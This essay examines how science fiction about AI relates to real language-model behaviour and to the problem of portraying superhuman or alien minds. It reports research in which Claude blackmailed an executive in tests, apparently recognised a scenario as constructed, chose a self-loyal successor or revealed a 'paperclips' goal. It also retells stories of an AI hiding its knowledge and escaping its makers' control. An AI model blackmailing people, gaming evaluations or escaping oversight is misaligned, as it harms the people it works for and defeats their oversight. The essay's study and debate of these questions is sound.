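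They then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave. They generated stories about well-behaved AIs, trained a model on them after pretraining, and compared it with a model not trained on them. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% when they trained a model on positive stories and a larger set of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. In tests on smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through further training with rewards.

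Many of the stories described a character's inner life, including how it set boundaries and coped with criticism. Kutasov and colleagues wrote them this way because the model's knowledge of characters draws heavily on human psychology. They aren't sure these descriptions were necessary, and any stories about kind AIs might have worked. Still, they tried to make a machine safer by giving its character the habits of a mentally healthy person, which would be an odd way to repair a mind with nothing human about it.

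These experiments show that the AI's name affects how a model behaves, and that new documents and stories can improve its behaviour in situations they don't mention. The experiments don't show that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the new material could have helped whatever the cause was. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they didn't train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail Kyle.

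Another of their results makes the source harder to identify. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%, even though the training included no stories about AIs. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI declined to misbehave, in scenes very similar to the tests, reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that also explained the AI's values reduced it to about 3%. Learning why an action is wrong seems to have helped more than seeing an AI refrain from it.

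The headline in The Next Web presented the inference about stories as fact, but the article quotes Anthropic as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. Such text covers much more than fiction, and could include news reports, forum arguments and warnings about AI.

One odd response suggests that language models do learn from warnings about AI risk. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence in which it was about to reveal its secret goal, and the model finished it with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a standard example in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged this goal. Philosophers, rather than Hollywood, made the example famous, so some of the bad role models in the training data come from people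 who were trying to prevent a disaster.

The improvement in later models may also be smaller than it looks. The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. But The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that Anthropic used its translation method on Claude Opus 4.6 in the scene with Kyle. The model refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It didn't mention that the situation might be a test, but the translations of its internal activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The refusal may have been sincere, or the model may have recognised a familiar story and responded the way its examiners wanted.

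### Models that read different things about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how text about AI affects a language model, which requires controlling its training data from the start. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were far smaller than the leading commercial models. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

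Each model then answered thousands of questions as an AI assistant, choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model chose between designing its successor to serve its developers' goals and secretly making the successor loyal to the model's own goals. The artificial documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks. The figures show how often each model chose the misaligned action.

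| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is large, and the similar result on the textbook questions shows that the model hadn't merely memorised the right answers. Text about AI does affect how an AI answers. This is much better evidence of cause than Anthropic's work on a finished product, because the models were built alike and differed in the text about AI they were trained on.

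The evidence that ordinary text makes models misaligned is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 45% suggests little preference either way. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the figure only to 51%, and did not raise it at all on the textbook questions. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the figure on the article questions rose to between 67% and 74%.

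Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same further training in helpfulness and safety, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to train bad behaviour out of a model that has a clear idea of it. If so, removing stories about AIs like HAL from the training data might not be the best way to prevent a model from behaving like them.

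These experiments also don't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and technical writing about AI as well as science fiction, and the artificial documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as stories and film plots. When Tice and colleagues tried adding only fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, it worked much less well than the targeted documents. Their explanation is that novels are mostly scenery and plot, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a raft journey to a question about shutting down an AI. Anthropic had more success with stories, but its models were more capable and its stories focused on the AI's reasoning.

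### Whether the films were wrong

Yudkowsky objected to human-like machines on screen because film-makers gave them human motives without any reason why a machine would have them. There is now a reason why language models would have them, because they learn from human writing, including writing about HAL, Skynet and Ava. A film that was wrong about machines when it came out could therefore help make its portrayal partly true, a pattern that Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment. Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as evidence about the future, but a story can be weak evidence about how a model trained on it will behave.

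Even so, a viewer of these films would probably predict the blackmail for the wrong reason. In the films, machines resist because they have become conscious or because people have mistreated them. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Claude threatened Kyle because the scene resembled a story and its safety training hadn't covered that kind of situation. *The Terminator* gives viewers no reason to expect that a machine's behaviour could depend on its name, or that its makers could improve it with a few thousand stories.

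The idea in *Westworld* that cruelty turns machines against us also deserves more credit than it once did. Marks and colleagues recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. They argue that if the model portrays the Assistant as a person whom humans have mistreated, it may also portray the resentment and revenge that usually follow. This could happen even if the model doesn't suffer, because it was trained on many stories about people. It is a prediction from their theory, and they report no case in which a model took revenge.

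All of this assumes that the character is the part that matters. Marks and colleagues contrast two pictures of the model behind it. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In the other, it is a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster that wears a friendly mask and pursues its own goals. People who think AI is alien borrowed the shoggoth from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

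An experiment with an imaginary coin shows why the question is hard to settle. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they will give it a harmless probability puzzle if a coin lands heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such examples, the version that had gone through only pretraining was close to even. The preferences of the Assistant, the character the model is trained to play, had somehow affected the user's words. This could mean that something behind the character has preferences, or only that the character's habits affect everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which explanation is right.

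If real AI systems have something behind the character they present, *Ex Machina* is a better guide to them than *Westworld*, because Caleb can learn so little from Ava's charm about what she will do. *Westworld* is closer to the truth if the character is all there is to understand, as it is with the hosts. Either way, film-makers have no reason so far to stop inventing dangerous machines, since adding examples of AI behaving well improved Tice and colleagues' models more than removing text about AI did.

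## Whether a story can convey a mind that is alien and more able than ours

A film-maker who wanted to show a machine both stranger and cleverer than Ava would face two problems. Authors can't write out the thoughts of someone much cleverer than they are, because they would have to be that clever to think them. Audiences also struggle to follow a character whose motives they don't share. The first problem comes from the machine's ability and the second from its alien motives, so solving one may not help with the other.

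### Vinge's chimpanzee and Campbell's letter

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into the first problem early in his career. In 1962, while still at school, he planned a story about the first man to link his mind to a computer. His younger sister told him it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee used in the early trials. So he wrote "Bookworm, Run!", in which a chimpanzee called Norman gains access to everything the American government knows. Norman escapes from an underground base and detects a spy the authorities missed. But he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and copies his plans from adventure stories. Vinge could write the character because Norman knows a great deal but thinks like a child.

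Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he once tried to write a story about a man with superhuman intelligence, and that John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

Many writers have avoided the problem of portraying a superhuman mind by killing the character. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents*, Chiang gives the example of *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), usually considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence, whose boy genius dies before he can do much. In two later stories, superhuman characters die or regress before they can carry out their plans to conquer humankind. *Ex Machina* lets Ava live but ends with her at a busy intersection, before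 Garland has to decide what she does with her freedom.

The blogger James Wallace Harris thinks Campbell's answer was silly. In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), he points out that Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. Harris thinks a writer could describe a superior mind by what it perceives and does, just as we can study a dog's senses and work out what it notices even though we can't imagine being a dog. However, his most convincing examples are only slightly superhuman, such as the genetically selected people in the film *Gattaca*, and he admits that Arthur C. Clarke's transformed humans are almost impossible to imagine. The dog example also counts against him, because the mind being described is less able than the person describing it. Campbell was worried about the reverse,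 and Harris grants that a dog may not comprehend someone reading a book.

Authors have some advantages over their characters. They can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second, look up what they don't know, and decide in advance that a plan will work. These advantages are enough to portray a mind like ours that runs faster, which Vinge (1993) calls "weak superhumanity" in *Technological Singularity*. They may not be enough to portray "strong superhumanity", which would differ from us in more than speed. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, even if it ran fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life.

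The second problem would remain even for an author of unlimited intelligence. According to Reactor's *Embracing the Impossible Puzzle of Stanislaw Lem's Solaris*, Campbell challenged writers to invent a creature whose thinking matches or surpasses a human's but is "not like a man". Authors who narrate such a creature from its own point of view often begin by giving it a familiar wish. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, describes Elefsis, an AI in a novella by Catherynne Valente, whose first feeling is a longing to connect with other AIs it senses on a network. It then wants to be less stupid and to talk to the child of its host family. Readers can easily follow Elefsis because it resembles a lonely child. Other authors leave out the strange mind's thoughts and follow a human trying to understand it, as Caleb tries to understand Ava.

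### What a weak chess player can foresee

Yudkowsky uses chess in *Belief in Intelligence* to show how much a weaker mind can know about a stronger one. He can't predict Garry Kasparov's next move. He would make the same guess for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster in the same position, because he plays too badly to tell their levels apart. But he still confidently expects Kasparov to beat the grandmaster.

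Predicting a much stronger chess player's moves is far harder than predicting the result of the game. Under the standard chess rating formula, a casual player rated 1,200 could expect to score about one point in 13,000 games against Kasparov at his peak rating of 2,851. Even if that player guessed each of Kasparov's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing all of them in a 40-move game would be 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion.

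An author can therefore show that a character is cleverer than everyone else without knowing how such a character thinks. The audience needs to see a capable opponent, some moves whose purpose is unclear, and the opponent's defeat. Ava's power cuts and her questions about Caleb's life are such moves, since their full use becomes clear only later. The author still has to invent moves that look good in hindsight. To a viewer who shares Watts's doubts about the single circuit breaker, the plan begins to look like a screenwriter's convenience.

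The chess prediction also depends on knowing what the player wants. Yudkowsky compares it to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will end up at the airport because he knows his friend is trying to get there. One commenter objects that this isn't strange, since a thermostat also keeps a room at 20°C while nobody can say when it will switch the heating on. The method therefore works for any system with a known goal, clever or not. If the driver were a stranger who hadn't said where they were going, the passenger couldn't predict the destination either. A machine with alien motives is like that stranger, so the chess example solves only the problem of predicting a more able mind whose goal we know.

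### Lem's ocean and Lem's computer

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem addressed the problem of motive in *Solaris* (1961), a novel about a planet covered by an ocean that seems to think. Scientists have studied the ocean for more than a century and can describe in detail what it does, but not why. Then it makes living copies of people from the memories of the researchers on its space station. The psychologist Kris Kelvin wakes to find a copy of his wife, who killed herself years earlier. The copy doesn't know that she is one. Nobody learns whether the ocean meant her as a gift, an experiment or a punishment, or meant anything at all.

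Lem (2002) wrote that in *Solaris* he wanted to show people meeting something that "cannot be reduced to human concepts, ideas or images". He complained that science fiction nearly always assumed that aliens were playing a game with us, usually war, whose rules we would sooner or later understand. He tried to remove anything that would let readers treat the ocean as a person. The human characters don't know what the ocean is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything. Its ability is still obvious, because it can build a person from a memory, which no human laboratory could do.

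However, showing only the ocean's effects gives readers little reason beyond the scientists' theories to think it is intelligent, because a storm also has large effects without any stated motive. The method conveys strangeness well but is less suited to showing one mind outwitting another.

The alien in *Solaris* is the ocean, but the character readers can love is the copy of Kelvin's wife, who has a human face and human grief. *We are only seeking Man* (Helford, 1992) quotes a character who says of space explorers, "We have no need of other worlds. We need mirrors." The film adaptations moved further towards the human story. In an interview in Bereś's *Rozmowy ze Stanisławem Lem*, Lem complains that Andrei Tarkovsky's 1972 film ends with a hut on an island, which he calls "emotional sauce". Some American reviewers described Steven Soderbergh's 2002 version as a romance in space. Lem hadn't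 seen it, but replied that a book about love between a man and a woman would not have been called *Solaris*.

Later novelists also made the idea easier to accept. *The “alien” alien in Stanislaw Lem’s Solaris* (Rieger, 2022) gives the example of Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama*, in which a huge alien ship crosses the solar system and ignores the people who explore it. At the end they learn that it came to refuel. Its builders remain unknown, but readers can easily understand a stop for fuel.

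Lem tried the opposite method in *Golem XIV*, where the machine talks at length. The American military builds Golem as a supreme strategist, but it declares no interest in military supremacy and takes up philosophy. The Pentagon lends it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it gives lectures. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem introduces the lectures with a foreword by an invented scientist, who says he left out most of what Golem says, partly because no living person would understand it. This is an ingenious answer to Campbell, because the book leaves out the thoughts that nobody could write.

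According to the foreword, Golem also lacks almost all human motives, including the desire for power, and shares only our curiosity. It can take on any personality, and it imitates feelings because this helps people understand it more accurately. It can also model a listener well enough to predict what he will say much later. An even stranger machine, Honest Annie, stopped answering people after nine months of education, and even Golem can't understand her. Lem keeps her offstage, the approach Vinge recommended.

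But Lem had to write Golem's lectures himself. He says that Golem's views are generally his own, expressed with more emphasis, and compares the book to a "magnifying projector". He rejects some of them, such as the claim that human emotions are redundant. Readers still mostly get the opinions of a very clever man, including his misanthropy, which he says is stronger in Golem. *Golem XIV* conveys that a superior mind would have more to say, but it is less successful at showing what that would be.

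### Blindsight, Arrival and Her

The aliens in Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) solve problems faster than people do but are not conscious. A human crew meets their vessel, which calls itself Rorschach and speaks fluent English learned from human transmissions. The crew's linguist eventually concludes that it understands nothing it says. Watts borrows from the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives good answers in Chinese by following a rule book.

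Watts conveys the aliens' ability well when one of them stays unseen by moving only during the quick jumps of human eyes, when the brain takes in very little. Few readers would have thought of this, but they can understand it as soon as a character explains it, so they get some sense of facing a more able mind. Watts also imagines that a mind without a self might take human talk for an attack, because messages full of feelings and private concerns take effort to decode and yield nothing useful.

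Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, whose aliens are intelligent but not conscious, separates intelligence from feeling more clearly than *Ex Machina* or *Westworld* does. But the aliens still seem partly human when they treat our signals as an attack, because self-defence is a motive we recognise. Watts also needs a human narrator, Siri Keeton, who lost half his brain to surgery as a child and observes other people without sharing their feelings. Part of the novel's emotional interest is whether he will regain that ability. The novel makes unconscious intelligence easy to imagine, though it can't show that it is possible.

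In *Arrival*, Denis Villeneuve's 2016 film of Chiang's "Story of Your Life", the aliens experience time differently from humans. The linguist Louise Banks learns their written language, in which a whole sentence forms a circle with no first word, and starts to remember events that haven't happened yet. The film begins with scenes of her daughter's life and early death, which look like flashbacks until the audience learns, late in the film, that they take place in the future. Viewers then have to reorder what they have seen, which is briefly something like what Louise is learning to do. Of the works discussed here, *Arrival* comes closest to letting people feel how an alien mind works as well as observe the results.

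The idea that learning a language could let someone remember the future goes far beyond the science. Psychologists have found that languages can slightly affect how speakers perceive things such as colours. *Arrival* uses the alien experience of time to tell a story about a mother who chooses to have a child she knows she will lose. The film also gives the aliens an understandable motive, because they will need humanity's help in 3,000 years. In Chiang's story, nobody learns why they came or left.

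Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) begins with a thoroughly human-like machine and makes it less like us as the story goes on. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system he knows only as a voice. Late in the film he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. The two numbers convey, better than a speech would, that the mind he thought he knew was never like a person's in capacity or kind. She compares talking to him to reading a book she loves in which the words have drifted far apart. Then she and the other operating systems leave for somewhere she can't describe.

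Jonze thus keeps the superior part of Samantha's life offscreen, just as Lem ends Golem's story with what Lem.pl's *Golem XIV* calls an "inexplicable departure from the human world". But the film still presents her departure in human terms. Scarlett Johansson's voice is tender and regretful, and Theodore experiences the departure as a break-up. A machine that had really outgrown him might have stopped replying, as Honest Annie did, but the audience would then have lost the character it cared about.

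### Why Ava leaves Caleb behind

After Nathan dies, Ava asks Caleb whether he will stay where he is. She covers her mechanical body with skin from earlier models, puts on a dress and leaves. Caleb, locked in behind glass, shouts and hammers at the door, but she ignores him. A viewer who knew that she wanted to get out could have predicted that she would succeed, much as a weak chess player can predict that Kasparov will win. Caleb's fate was harder to predict, because it depended on whether she had ever cared about him.

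One interpretation is that Ava acts as a ruthless human prisoner might. Caleb came as her captor's guest and judged her from the free side of the glass. He also knows what she is, so he could expose her or expect love in return for his help. Human fugitives have killed witnesses for similar reasons. Ava has told Nathan that she hates him, and she smiles on her way out, when she has nobody left to charm. If the smile is sincere, she feels something that a person who had escaped from such a house might also feel.

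The other interpretation is that Caleb no longer matters to Ava once he has helped her escape. She doesn't insult or strike him, and nothing in the scene requires her to want him dead. Garland's screenplay partly supports this reading with a shot that he left out of the finished film. It shows the helicopter pilot from Ava's point of view, and when he speaks, the audience hears pulses of sound instead of words. This fits Garland's remark that a sentient AI wouldn't be like a human. But the shot would have shown only that Ava's inner workings are alien, and a mind that hears speech as pulses could still hold a grudge against Caleb.

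We can't tell from the act alone which of these interpretations is right. Even a machine with no feelings about Caleb would have a reason to leave him there, because he could tell people what she is. It would help to know what Ava would do if releasing him carried no risk, since a vengeful prisoner would still leave him and a merely cautious one would let him go. The same uncertainty could arise if a real system deceived the developers who had restricted it and escaped. Some people would say that it resented its treatment, and others that it was only removing an obstacle.

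The horror of the scene does seem to depend on Ava's human-like surface. If a faulty automatic lock had trapped Caleb, he would be just as doomed, but viewers would call it an accident. Betrayal requires an earlier appearance of friendship. A friendly voice might have won Caleb's trust without a face, but some human-like behaviour is necessary. On the second interpretation, the surface also reveals the alien mind, because viewers notice Ava's indifference only when she fails to respond as a person with her face would. The weakness of this method is that viewers can explain the failure by taking her for a different type of human, such as a seductress or a psychopath.

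Critics have interpreted Ava as both human-like and alien. White and the feminist critics saw her as a human type, while the ending frightened Brumfiel because he couldn't tell what she was thinking. These critics write or broadcast for a living, so their reactions don't show how common either interpretation is among audiences. Morning Consult's poll asked Americans whether they liked the film. Researchers could learn more by asking viewers why Ava left Caleb and what she would have done if he could never tell anyone about her.

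### Fiction written to persuade

Yudkowsky, who warns against treating invented events as evidence, has also used fiction to argue about AI. His 2008 story "That Alien Message" gives the reader the AI's point of view by having people stand for the AI and much slower-thinking beings stand for its human developers. The people of an imaginary Earth, much brighter on average than we are, discover that they live in a simulation run by these beings. Because they think so much faster, they have ages to study each scrap of information that comes in from outside. They work out the outside world's physics, hide how much they know, and take control before the slow beings realise what is happening.

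Yudkowsky's story cleverly avoids the problem of motive by casting humans in the machine's role. It also makes speed easier to grasp than a figure for calculations per second would. However, its heroes are quick, clever humans, so it depicts what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Readers also want the heroes to win because the heroes want to survive, and Yudkowsky gave them that wish by making them human. The story helps show that a fast mind could learn more from a little data than its makers expect, but it gives no reason to think that a machine would want to take over.

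*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, relies on fiction even more. One of its three parts is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its makers' control, which leads to the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares use the plot to illustrate how this could happen, not to forecast the exact steps.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that such stories take the place of evidence. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded, and begin by acknowledging that critics think their own work will destroy the world. The book's central claim is that current training methods will give AIs alien motives. In the chapter defending this claim, Barnett and colleagues found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company training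 an AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems. They compare the method to theology because it uses parables and abstract reasoning to describe immensely powerful beings that don't exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite real cases in an online appendix to their book, including Claude's blackmail, another model's cheating on programming tasks and chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that all the listed behaviours are distinctly human, and that they are rare among the millions of conversations people have with AIs every day. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in the book that companies train chatbots repeatedly until they sound friendly, so the friendliness is weak evidence about their goals. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would justify suspecting that a co-worker who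 brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The comparison with the colleague is weak. We trust him partly because he has the same kind of brain as other people, whose habits we know well, and because nobody repeatedly adjusted that brain until he acted friendly. So Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair reason to discount friendly behaviour, but they still need separate evidence that the hidden goals are hostile.

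One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected that some risks may appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them before any direct evidence exists. If a human can think of a way for a machine to deceive its trainers, a more capable machine might think of it too. Another reader said the dispute over alien preferences was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

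The Sable story combines two claims that are better judged separately. The first is that humans would probably lose to a far more capable opponent whose aims conflicted with theirs. The chess example already supports this claim, and the story only makes it vivid. The second is that current training will produce such aims. The story can't support this claim because its writers chose Sable's aims, so Barnett and colleagues are right to demand evidence. But they use invented cases too. To argue that developers will have time to correct mistakes, they imagine engineers making humans smarter over many generations. That example clarifies their reasoning, but it isn't evidence of how quickly AI will improve.

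Real events since the essay appeared haven't settled the matter. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against the hope that harmful behaviour would stay confined to tests. But the agents were working on a task people had given them, so the break-in isn't clear evidence of hidden alien aims.

### Stories about machines as they are

Nina Beguš, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wants fiction to help people understand machines without portraying them as human. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she calls for "fictional works that consider machines for what they are" and explore what their intelligence and creativity could be. She proposes a discipline, the "artificial humanities", that would use literature and philosophy alongside science, because she thinks the responsibility for AI is too great for technologists alone.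 In her view, fiction suits this work because it doesn't have to match existing technology and so lets the public experiment with ideas.

Her proposal differs from the more common request for hopeful stories. The Future of Life Institute has helped run a competition for television scripts about fair uses of AI. In the winning script, AI serves every resident of a town equally until a rare murder disturbs the peace. Another entry features AI advisers equipped with Indigenous wisdom. Such stories may correct the assumption that AI always ends in disaster. But a wise and kindly machine can be just as humanlike as a vengeful one, so making the machine a friend instead of a villain doesn't necessarily teach audiences how machines work.

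The expectations people absorb from fiction may also matter in practice. According to Scientific American, researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that users who expect a chatbot to be manipulative can start a hostile feedback loop in which it behaves as they expected. Fiction could therefore affect a chatbot through its users as well as through its training text.

Beguš's proposal is difficult to follow because researchers still disagree about what the machines are. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute says in the same article that real AI systems have no malevolence or human intent, but the blackmail tests make it harder to say what a writer should portray instead of these. Writers could begin with facts that don't depend on resolving this disagreement. For example, a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation with a chatbot and get a different promise from it. An author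 wouldn't need superhuman intelligence to write that scene, and the audience could follow a character who had relied on the first promise.
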